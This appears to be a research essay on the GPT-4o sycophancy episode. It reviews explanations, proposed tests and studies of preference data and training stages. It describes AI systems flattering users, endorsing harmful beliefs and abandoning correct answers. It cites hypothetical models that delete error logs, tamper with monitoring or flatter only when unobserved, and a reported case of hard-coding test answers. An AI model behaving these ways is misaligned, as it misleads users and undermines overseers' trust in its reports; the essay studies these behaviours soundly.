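Finally, agreement should be the right response to some prompts. Otherwise a model that never changes its answer would score very well. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested six models on factual questions, attributing a conflicting claim either to the user or to a trustworthy source, such as a textbook. Models that accepted users' claims more often also tended to accept reliable sources' claims more often. If HH had become more likely to accept new claims from any source, it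 would have looked more sycophantic without having learned anything specific about approval.

Matched pairs of prompts would help to distinguish these possibilities. In one pair, a user might dispute a correct answer and then an incorrect one. In another, a user might stop taking medicine on a doctor's advice and then because of a spiritual awakening. The model should encourage only the patient who is following a doctor's advice. If it encouraged both equally, it would be failing to tell the two cases apart.

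Without such a test, the best-supported finding is that HH praised people excessively across several topics. Ordinary users and people deliberately testing it both reported this, OpenAI's own testers had noticed over-the-top validation before the launch, and the company admitted the flattery. There is also good evidence that HH sometimes endorsed dangerous choices and delusional beliefs, though it comes mostly from tests designed to provoke such responses. The claims that HH fuelled anger and urged impulsive acts depend largely on OpenAI's statements, and no public evidence shows that it gave up correct answers more readily than GG. The change clearly affected a wide range of topics, but it could have involved as few as two behaviours, praising users and endorsing whatever they had already decided.

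## What would each explanation of a wide change predict?

If HH did please people in all the ways that OpenAI listed on 2 May, at least four explanations would still fit. They differ on what the model had learned and when, and so on how it would behave in conversations unlike any in its training.

### Four explanations

HH may have had a shared approval-seeking disposition. People who use ChatGPT to write novels, fix code or get through a bad week like very different answers, which may have little in common except that someone liked them. That common element might be easier for a network to learn than hundreds of separate responses. The network would then estimate what each user wanted to hear, and its praise, agreement and shared outrage would all come from that estimate. In a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes, the researcher Ajeya Cotra described an extreme version in which "Sycophant"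 models "very literally and single-mindedly pursue human approval". Georgetown Law's definition of sycophancy echoes that wording.

Separate habits could produce the same list of behaviours. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well in each conversation, so a broad signal could have strengthened praise for poems, concessions in arguments and sympathy for grievances together. These behaviours need no common cause inside the model, as the earlier example of weighted rewards showed. Their common feature is that users like them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people who discussed real conflicts with a sycophantic AI became more eager to keep using it.

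If the April update weakened a restraint, GPT-4o had already learned to please before then. It may have picked up the tendency from its original training text, from example answers or from previous rounds of preference training, with the primary reward signal hiding most of it until the April changes loosened that restraint. This explanation is the closest to OpenAI's own account, and it explains how an update that the company thought subtle could change so much. One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* describes a "steady trend" of growing sycophancy in GPT-4o, which the update amplified. But the same trend would be expected if each update had taught the model a little more flattery, so it doesn't show that anything had been holding the behaviour back.

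The last explanation is that the model's character changed. OpenAI said in its statement of 29 April that it had adjusted GPT-4o's "default personality" to make it feel more intuitive and effective. If the model took on the manner of an effusive friend, it may also have started agreeing with users more, because effusive friends in books and on the internet rarely criticise people's plans. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A small push towards warmth could then bring in traits that training had never rewarded. If this explanation is right, the OpenAI testers who worried about tone and style had noticed the sycophancy without calling it that.

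Several of these explanations could be true together. Only the shared disposition and separate habits conflict directly, and even then each could be right about different behaviours. HH could have had one tendency behind its praise and its emotional validation, plus an unrelated habit of giving way in arguments. A weakened restraint is compatible with either explanation, since it could have released one general tendency or a collection of habits. A change of character, like a shared disposition, would give the behaviours a single source, but it doesn't depend on what the user likes, so an effusive character would stay effusive even with someone who finds it exhausting.

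### Why breadth is weak evidence

How much should a wide change in behaviour raise anyone's confidence in a shared disposition? Bayes' rule gives the answer once the probabilities are fixed:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the result under a shared disposition ÷ its probability under separate habits).

Suppose someone starts out thinking the two explanations are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. A shared disposition would very probably produce a wide change, say with probability 0.9, but a broad signal that taught separate habits would probably produce one too, say 0.8. After seeing a wide change, their odds become 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125 to 1, and their belief in the shared disposition rises from 50% to about 53%.

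A result with probability 0.8 under a shared disposition and 0.2 under separate habits would multiply the odds by four and raise the same person's belief to 80%. A sceptic who started at 20% would reach 50%. Matching that effect would take about twelve independent results as weak as breadth, and dozens of screenshots of one chatbot flattering people in one week are far from independent.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the 0.8 for separate habits. It is high because the user feedback signal drew on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which cover almost everything. A wide change is evidence for a disposition only to the extent that it goes beyond what training covered. If OpenAI had rewarded the model only for praising poems, the probability of a wide change under separate habits would have been perhaps 0.1, and seeing one would have raised the probability of a disposition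 to 90%.

A narrow change would have been stronger evidence than the wide one. In the original figures, a narrow change had a probability of 0.1 under a disposition and 0.2 under separate habits, so seeing one would have lowered the probability of a disposition to about 33%.

Cotra imagines a neural network learning to recognise invented objects called "thneebs" from images in which every thneeb is red and has the same shape. The network may have learned the shape or the colour, since both rules fit all the images. (She writes that researchers have found networks usually go for colour, whereas people go for shape.) Showing it more red thneebs would not reveal which rule it had learned, but showing it the right shape in the wrong colour beside the wrong shape in red would. Similarly, more examples of HH flattering people in everyday conversations would not show which explanation of its behaviour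 is right.

OpenAI has also seen another correction spread too far. According to VentureBeat, Joanne Jang told Reddit users after the rollback that early attempts to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models invent, had produced models that hedged compulsively. Hardly anyone enjoys constant hedging, so approval was probably not involved. A reward can evidently overshoot in many kinds of conversation without teaching the model to please people.

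### Tests that would tell them apart

#### Transfer to unrewarded situations

One test is to reward a model for overpraising poems and then check whether it gives up correct answers when users object, which training never rewarded. A shared disposition to please should carry over from praise to factual disputes. A habit of overpraising poems might spread to similar work, such as short stories, but it should not make the model give up a correct date when a user disputes it.

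HH is a poor subject for this test because nobody outside OpenAI knows which conversations its training covered, and users could rate almost any kind. A clean test needs a new model trained with a deliberately narrow reward, and researchers would have to measure its behaviour before that training starts. If the model was already inclined to concede arguments, the reward for praise may only have weakened whatever held that inclination back. If its tone also becomes gushing when it summarises a document for another computer program, where there is nobody to please, a change of character becomes a more likely explanation.

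#### Suppressing one form

A developer can also do the reverse, training a model to show less of one behaviour and measuring the others. Suppose a model overpraises 60% of weak poems, gives way in 30% of arguments and endorses 20% of furious messages. The developer trains it on poems alone until it overpraises only 10% of the weak ones. The other two rates should stay near 30% and 20% if the habits are separate, but both should fall if the habits share a source.

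Such a test requires narrow training. OpenAI's emergency system prompt was too general to serve as one, because a single instruction can reduce many separate habits at once, just as a broad reward can create them.

Steven Adler told Goldman that a developer who tells a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Open praise would then fall while subtler forms of sycophancy stayed the same or increased. An increase would also count against the idea that these are separate habits, because it would suggest that the model was replacing one way of pleasing people with another. No change in the subtler forms would best support that idea.

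#### Following a particular user's taste

Most people like praise, so flattery alone can't show whether a model is seeking approval or simply praising everyone. The two explanations predict different responses to a user who dislikes praise. Suppose a novelist has mentioned several times how much she valued an editor who criticized her drafts harshly, and then submits an excellent chapter. A model that seeks her approval should become harsh and perhaps invent faults. A model with a habit of praise would call the chapter wonderful, but so would an honest model. To distinguish those two, the test should also include a bad chapter from a user who loves compliments, which only the honest model should criticize.

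The novelist must not ask for harsh criticism, or the model could pass by following instructions. Her preference has to come from context, such as the memories that ChatGPT saves from earlier conversations. In *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects memory to make sycophancy more effective, because the model knows which answers would please that particular user. OpenAI had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy, but this leaves the question open, since a count of flattering answers would miss a model that had learned to please its sterner users by criticising them.

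Failing this test would be less conclusive than passing it. The user feedback signal pooled ratings from very many people, so a model might have learned to please the average user without adjusting to individuals.

#### Finding new means

The most demanding test gives the model a way to win approval that it never encountered in training. For instance, a model running a long task might find that half of it has failed and have the chance to delete the error log before reporting back. Cotra expected strong Sycophant models to do things like this. She suggested that they might lie, cover up bad news and tamper with the cameras or sensors that people use to check on them. Her examples include a financial adviser that puts clients into Ponzi schemes because the apparent returns delight them.

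A collection of habits learned in chat should not lead a model to delete a log. But the test could miss a model that has the disposition and lacks the ability, and Cotra was writing about systems much more powerful than GPT-4o. A model could also hide a failure for reasons unrelated to approval. In the spring of 2025, programmers complained that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote expected answers directly into its code to pass automated tests. Mowshowitz repeats a guess that Anthropic had given it tasks that were too hard without guarding against that trick. An experimenter would therefore have to compare cases where a person will read the report with cases where only a program will.

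The table sets out the predictions, with breadth in the top row for comparison.

| Result | Shared disposition | Separate habits | Weakened restraint | Change of character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broad reward produces a wide change | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Pleasing spreads to very different, unrewarded situations | Yes | No, only to close relatives | Only where the older tendency already reached | Yes, where it suits the character |
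| Suppressing one form changes the others | Yes, usually lowering them | No | Only if the older tendency was a shared one | Yes, if the tone changes too |
| Behaviour follows what this user would approve of | Yes, unless it targets the average user | No | Only if the older tendency did | No, the manner is the same for everyone |
| The model finds new means of winning approval | Yes, if it is able enough | No | Only if the older tendency did | Only means that suit the character |

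Many predictions in the weakened restraint column are conditional because that explanation doesn't specify what the restraint had been holding back. Comparing HH with earlier stages of the same model would test the explanation more directly.

Two successful tests, each favoring a disposition by four to one, would raise belief in it from 50% to about 94% if the tests were independent. They might not be, because an experimenter who misjudged what training had covered, for example, could invalidate both the transfer test and the search for new means.

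### A disposition is not yet a motive

A disposition is only a statistical regularity in how a model behaves. A model with a motive represents the user's approval as an outcome and chooses its responses because they lead to it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how networks could develop motives in this stronger sense, by learning to plan towards "internally-represented goals which generalize to broad scopes".

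A model could show the regularity without having the goal if it estimated from the whole conversation what answer the user hoped for, then shifted its reply a fixed distance towards that answer. It would praise the poet, sympathise with the angry user and be harsh with the novelist who loves harsh editors. The mechanism would work in situations that training never covered, because people's hopes show in almost anything they write. Weakening it would reduce every form of sycophancy at once. This model could therefore pass the tests of transfer, suppression and individual taste, and it would have an approval-seeking disposition by any reasonable standard. Yet it would never compare ways of winning approval or consider what happens after its reply, and it would have no reason to delete an error log.

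Of the four tests, the search for new means comes closest to testing for a motive. Another test would set approval now against approval later. Suppose that on the night before a wedding, the best man asks a model whether his speech is ready and says he'll report back afterwards. The speech is twenty minutes too long. Flattery would please him that night, while bluntly telling him to cut it would annoy him at first but earn his thanks the next day. The model with the fixed shift would flatter him. A model that pursued his approval over time might tell him the truth, and so appear less sycophantic. Flattery would not rule out a motive, though, because Cotra's Sycophants care only about making people happy in the short term.

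Training can't easily favour one arrangement over another if they produce the same answers. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as selecting patterns inside a model through the behaviour they cause, and a thumbs-up rewards a compliment equally whether it came from a habit, a fixed shift or a plan. But according to a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to "radically different outcomes in deployment", depending on what motivated it. The follow-up also acknowledges that the approach leaves out how a model's own reflection might change its motivations.

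Researchers don't agree on what would count as finding a motive. Some attribute goals to a system whenever doing so helps explain and predict its behaviour, while others look for distinct states inside the model that correspond to goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) contrasts these approaches and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If that is right, there may be no definite answer to whether HH wanted approval. A developer with a copy of the model could still find out whether its sycophancy would have spread to new situations.

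### How commentators read the episode

Some commentators saw HH as a warning about companies optimising for approval, and others saw it as a product whose faults better testing would have caught. Few of their arguments depend on a shared disposition.

In posts that appear in VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025), Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for 72 hours in November 2023, wrote that companies give models "a mandate to be a people pleaser at all costs". He thought models became sycophantic because they had no privacy in which to work out how to be both honest and polite. He saw this as the inevitable result of shaping a model's personality with A/B tests, not a mistake unique to OpenAI, and thought the same thing was happening to Microsoft's Copilot.

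That argument also works if the habits are separate. A newspaper that tests several headlines on its readers and keeps the most popular will drift towards clickbait, even though the headlines themselves have no goal of getting clicks.

In a longer post, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Shear goes further and contrasts how two kinds of training fail. Supervised fine-tuning can produce a model that copies the surface of good answers without understanding their purpose, while reinforcement learning can produce one that finds a shortcut to its reward. When the reward comes from solving mathematical problems, he thinks the only damage is answers that pass the test but are unsound. When it comes from users, he writes, the model "will TRY TO HACK OUR MINDS". Taken literally, this requires the model to have a motive, because trying involves choosing among ways to reach a goal. A more modest version of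 the claim requires no motive, because training could select replies that exploit people's vanity or loneliness even if the model had no representation of either.

Mowshowitz comes closest to asserting a shared disposition. He suggests that rewarded sycophancy may grow into "a generalized drive", and he similarly expects a model rewarded for cheating at programming in training to cheat in general. If separate habits turned out to explain HH, he would be wrong about the drive, but most of his other criticisms would still hold. For instance, he wanted OpenAI's hands-on testers to have a veto over launches and wanted a test for every instruction in the Model Spec, and both proposals make sense whatever the model had learned.

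Adler's remark about the model's "different goals" also sounds like a claim about motive, but his evidence doesn't distinguish a motive from a set of bad habits. He cited behaviour that contradicted the Model Spec, and bad habits would contradict it just as plainly.

Other writers blamed commercial incentives. Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, borrows a term for designs that manipulate people into doing what suits a company. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects called the episode "far from just being a training methodology problem" and tied it to the changing market for AI assistants. Both accounts concern what companies reward and don't explain what the model learned.

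OpenAI mostly read the episode as a failure of its launch process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it mainly concluded that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy. Willison called HH's behaviour "an AI personality bug". *The dangers of sycophancy*, a newsletter article from Transformer, called the release "extremely irresponsible" and said OpenAI's product testing must be far from sufficient. Those who saw a product fault could also be concerned about safety. Transformer worried most about people having psychotic episodes, and OpenAI itself now treated behaviour problems as seriously as its other safety risks.

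John Pressman, another writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that OpenAI's post did not contain enough detail to show whether this was "a deployment booboo or a five alarm fire".

HH could be a faulty product without a shared disposition behind its behaviours, but whether it had one affects how well OpenAI's remedy should work. If the behaviours were separate habits, OpenAI would need a test for each and would miss any habit that nobody had thought of. Mowshowitz raised this objection, asking what would happen with failures that the company wasn't specifically testing for. If the behaviours shared a source, they would rise and fall together, so good tests for a few of them should give warning of the rest. But if that source were a motive, a model able to recognise a test might flatter people only when it judged that nobody was checking, and the tests could miss it.

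## Does human feedback reward agreement everywhere, or was the tendency already there?

The user feedback signal came from conversations about almost everything, but users may not have rewarded pleasing answers in all of them. For example, they might upvote praise for a poem but downvote a reply that agrees with a wrong date. If people reward pleasing answers in nearly every kind of conversation, HH could have learned each behaviour directly from the signal, without transfer from one to another. If they do so in only a few kinds, something else must have caused the rest of the change, such as transfer, a tendency that GPT-4o already had, or a change of character.

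The earlier Bayes' rule calculation assumed that separate habits would produce a wide change with probability 0.8, so seeing one barely raised belief in a shared disposition. If users reward flattery in only some kinds of conversation, 0.8 is too high. With 0.4 instead, seeing a wide change would raise that belief from 50% to 69%.

### What people prefer

The view that human preferences drive sycophancy comes in large part from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer.

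*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* examined whether people's preferences encourage models to agree with users, using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability that people would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

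An answer can match a user's beliefs because the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore built a grader, a language model that first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then rates the reply's agreeableness on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. If the reply fails to challenge a claim that called for correction, the grader flags the reply as inappropriate agreement. A reply endorsing the claim that the Earth orbits the Sun and one endorsing the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space would score equally high for agreeableness, but the grader would flag only the second.

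Three of the researchers labelled 299 replies and discussed their disagreements. The grader matched their majority verdict 92% of the time. In all 24 mismatches, it flagged a reply that the humans had accepted, so its absolute rates of inappropriate agreement are probably too high. Comparisons between groups of replies should be less affected.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to three sets of preference data. In HH-RLHF, paid workers act as users and pick the more helpful answer. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website vote between two models' answers. In Community Alignment, which was designed to capture a wide range of values, people in five countries chose among four answers. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, and gives similar gaps for the stricter flags.

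| Gap between preferred and rejected answers, in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Agreeableness, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Agreeableness, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Agreeableness, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
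| Inappropriate pushback | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

Much of the preference for agreeable answers is harmless because it comes from conversations where the user had a point. On the stricter measure, people favoured sycophancy by at most 2.3 points. In Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, they avoided answers that wrongly contradicted the user by a slightly larger margin. A model trained on such choices might learn to contradict users less often, whether or not the users were right.

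Some groups of raters reward agreement more consistently than others. Community Alignment's raters hardly rewarded it, and sometimes preferred the less agreeable answer, but Chatbot Arena's voters rewarded it almost everywhere. The more agreeable answer won more often than it lost in every combination of subject and validity that Bhattacharjee and colleagues singled out and had enough Arena data to report. The gap was largest for invalid moral claims, where agreement is least appropriate.

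Some of these categories may be small, since the researchers required only a little over 100 comparisons to report a category. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, the standard error would be about 7 points. Chance could then easily explain Community Alignment's −2.3, but hardly Chatbot Arena's +23.4.

In all three datasets, people whose messages seemed to seek validation also generally favoured agreeable answers more than people who invited criticism did. When a Chatbot Arena user made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, the preference reversed, to −3.5 points. Chatbot Arena voters' preference for agreeable answers grew from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

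Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. That is fair for the three datasets together, but less convincing for Chatbot Arena, the one most like ordinary chatbot use. They also point out that a model rewarded for agreeing with people who are right may learn to agree in general, including with people who are wrong. They did not test this by training a model on the three datasets.

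### How a small bias grows

Shapira and colleagues show mathematically why even a preference of a few percentage points could have been enough to produce something like HH. When there are more than two possible answers, their formula multiplies the probability of each by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is again the optimisation pressure, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a user holds a false belief and the model agrees with it with probability p before training. Let A be the average of e^(βr) over the model's agreeing answers, and C the average over its correcting answers. After training, the probability of agreement is

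pA / (pA + (1 − p)C).

This is higher than p exactly when A is greater than C. When β is small, e^(βr) is roughly 1 + βr, so training increases agreement with false beliefs if the agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than the correcting ones.

The reward gets its bias from the raters. A common way to build a reward model assumes that if people prefer one answer to another with probability q, the two rewards differ by log(q/(1 − q)). Suppose there is one agreeing and one correcting answer, and raters choose the agreeing one 56% of the time, which is 6 points above an even split and about the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature. The rewards then differ by log(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.24β), where β is how strongly training favors higher rewards. With the same slight bias in the raters, a model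 that originally agreed 20% of the time would do so 24% of the time at β = 1, about 45% at β = 5 and 74% at β = 10.

A bias toward agreement need not favour either side of a debate. Raters may reward a model for agreeing with a user who wants higher taxes and for agreeing with one who wants lower taxes. Balancing the data between the two sides would not stop the model from learning to agree with users.

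However, more pressure doesn't always mean more sycophancy. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the remaining 1%, which are brilliant, have a reward of 3. Agreeing answers have a much higher average reward, so gentle training favours them. At β = 1, A is 2.7 and C is 1.2. At β = 3, training favours correction, because A is 20 but C is 82, and the brilliant corrections account for almost all of C. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, perhaps because that model also rewarded many other qualities.

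Shapira and colleagues also prove that counting wins can mislead. Raters may choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons and still produce a reward that favours correction on average, if a few agreeing answers lose almost every time. The gaps in the table above are based on counts of wins and losses, so they suggest which way training would push a model but don't prove it.

The experiments with public reward models have a weakness too. The agreeing answers came from a model told to support the user, and the correcting answers came from the same model told to put accuracy first. The reward models may have scored the agreeing answers highly as much for their encouraging style as for their content.

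### Agreement from graders and profiles

Besides people's choices, a bias towards agreement could come from rubrics, the written criteria that language models use to grade answers. Developers then train on those grades. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether rubrics for admirable values could reward sycophancy by accident. Claude Opus wrote rubrics for 20 values, including empathy, courtesy and mentorship, from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. Some rubrics came out badly, including the one for social harmony, which favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

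For each value, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. They then tested both on about 3,300 messages written to get a model to endorse a false, harmful or distorted claim. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposites, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference had been 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training stopped. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 5.98 points.

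The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can increase sycophancy, but not how often this happens. With a neutral grader, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 37.89%, about two points lower than with the rubrics that emphasised the values, so most of the inappropriate agreement in this model did not depend on them.

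Agreement can also increase without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same messages inviting inappropriate agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the fictional user who sent them. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points when the profile came directly before the message. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the two. Someone else's profile made little difference. A long conversation about science, mathematics and coding reduced agreement by 1.45 points, so extra text alone does not explain the increase.

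All 14 models agreed more when they had the matching profile. The rate of agreement rose by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by about 17.5 for GPT-4o, from 28% to 46%. The researchers ran this test long after OpenAI had withdrawn HH, so they presumably used another version of GPT-4o. Still, the result makes it more plausible that ChatGPT's memory, which gives the model similar information, worsened sycophancy in some conversations, as OpenAI said it had. The profiles and messages were synthetic, and the researchers think the effects would probably be smaller with real users, who reveal themselves less clearly.

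A model that agrees more when it knows whom it is talking to might be seeking that person's approval, or it might just have more reason to believe them. The messages used details of each person's life, such as credentials in an unrelated field, and a profile that confirms those credentials gives a model a reason to trust the claim.

GPT-4o's behaviour without a profile is ambiguous in a similar way. It agreed inappropriately with 45% of messages from users who seemed closed to criticism and 20% of messages from users who invited it. A fixed habit of agreeing would not produce that difference, but either a disposition to please or simply following the instructions of users who ask for criticism would.

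### When sycophancy appears in training

If human preferences were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic when developers train them on preference data. Outsiders can't check this for GPT-4o, but the developers of some smaller models have released copies saved after each stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested such copies of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families.

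The researchers used three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user argues against it. A set of opinion questions, called Perez after its lead author, measures how often a model sides with the user's stated view. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as validating users, accepting their assumptions and avoiding direct advice. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

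| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
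| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of them, by an average of 4.2 points. It made OLMo 3 more sycophantic on every test but didn't make SmolLM3 more sycophantic on any. It raised Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions by 7.2 points but lowered its tendency to abandon correct answers by 5.8 points. If both behaviours came from one tendency that training strengthened or weakened, they should have moved in the same direction.

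The 92% figure slightly understates the effect of preference training. A model that ignored the user's view would score about 50% on the opinion questions, so only the excess over 50 counts as sycophancy. Tülu 3's excess was 34.8 points before preference training and 42.0 afterwards, so supervised fine-tuning had brought the excess to 83% of its level after preference training.

OLMo 3's largest late increase, 11.7 points on the opinion questions, came during a final round of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify, rather than during either of these stages. Yang and colleagues don't explain the increase. It is hard to reconcile with any account in which sycophancy comes only from people's ratings, because this kind of reward doesn't depend on whether anyone liked the answer.

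They then looked for sycophancy in the training data. For each model, they compared its internal activations when it agreed with a user's opinion and when it disagreed, which gave them a steering direction for sycophancy. Adding this direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic on new prompts but had little effect on OLMo 3. They scored each training example by how strongly it activated the direction. On average, examples for supervised fine-tuning and preference training scored about the same, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many supervised fine-tuning examples. In every model family, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning.

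Those scores may reflect tone as well as sycophancy. The highest-scoring datasets contain many words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", and often describe named characters, while the lowest-scoring datasets are drier and more factual. Within the preference data, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, so preference training favoured the direction somewhat.

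A more serious difficulty is that larger models wrote much of the text used for supervised fine-tuning, and those models had already been through preference training. A small model that imitates their answers could inherit sycophancy that they learned from human ratings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Their results therefore show that the models they tested were sycophantic before their own preference training, but human preferences may still have been the original cause.

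### Deferring to claims and giving in to objections

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured different things. They tested 13 versions of models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. They measured separately how strongly a model favours its own answer over the one the user suggests and how far the suggestion moves the model. A simple count of changed answers combines the two.

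In an invented example, a model gives the correct answer, A, a probability of 60% and a wrong answer, B, 20%. A's lead, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, is log(60/20), or about 1.1. If the user says "I think the answer is B" and this reduces the lead by 1.5, the model switches to B. After further training, the same model gives A 95% and B 1%, a lead of about 4.6. The same suggestion still reduces the lead by 1.5, but the model keeps its answer. A test that counted only changed answers would show the trained model as less sycophantic, even though the user's suggestion had the same effect on the lead.

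Yao and colleagues found that training after the base stage roughly doubled these leads in some cases and multiplied them by 20 in others. This may be one reason the fine-tuned models in the table above had lower SycEval scores than the base models.

They also found that deference to a claim made alongside the question comes from the original training text. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger known for being wrong. The researchers compared ten pairs of suggestions in each base model and the finished model trained from it, across four datasets. In 196 of 200 cases, the same suggestion in the pair had the stronger effect on both models. Some of this influence has little to do with deference, because even a neutral mention of an option had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

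The tendency to give in to an objection developed differently. When a model answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that the researchers could test this way mostly kept their answers, but every later version gave them up more often. The finished models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. They gave in even more readily when the user named another answer, and several did so almost regardless of how firmly they had held the original one. That looks more like compliance than weighing evidence.

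This capitulation was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. Yang and colleagues saw the same decrease in Tülu 3 and a similar increase in OLMo 3. Both studies found that the behaviour appears before preference training, which can then strengthen or weaken it depending on how the developer does it.

Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned correct answers more often than their fine-tuned versions, while Yao and colleagues found that base models rarely did so. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the disagreement. In SycEval, the user's rebuttals escalate from a simple objection to arguments and citations, and the base model writes a free-form answer that another model judges. Yao and colleagues used an objection with no argument and read the model's choice directly from the probabilities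 of the answer letters. Since base models defer to claims, a model that ignores a bare objection might well change its answer when the rebuttal is full of claims.

Neither study closes the question. Yao and colleagues cite work by Blank and others which found that capitulation grows mainly during preference training.

### How close are these studies to ChatGPT's ratings?

No public dataset contains the ratings OpenAI used. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three datasets Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, because its voters are real users. But those voters see two answers side by side and know they are comparing models, whereas a ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up sees one answer and chooses to react to it. If delighted or annoyed people click more often, the ratings will overrepresent strong reactions.

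*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses thumbs ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to study whether people like interactions that could weaken their own judgement or control. Even real ratings like these leave a good deal unclear, because each one covers a whole conversation and there is no record of how the same user would have rated a different reply. OpenAI would also lack that comparison if it wanted to learn from its ratings whether people who upvoted flattery would have preferred candour.

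ChatGPT users also judge answers to their own questions, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes ratings more sycophantic. The datasets give this idea mixed support. Chatbot Arena's users favoured agreement with invalid moral claims far more than HH-RLHF's paid workers did, as the idea predicts. Across all claims, however, the paid workers favoured both agreeable answers and inappropriate agreement slightly more.

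Naveed and Fain (2026) tested this more directly in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. About 400 people rated their own conversations with GPT-5.4-mini. Half discussed political topics, and half asked for feedback on emails they had written. Each person used one of four versions of the model: the default, an "objective" version instructed to put accuracy before agreement, or one of two versions instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees. In a separate test of factual questions under repeated pushback, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most sycophantic 8.7%.

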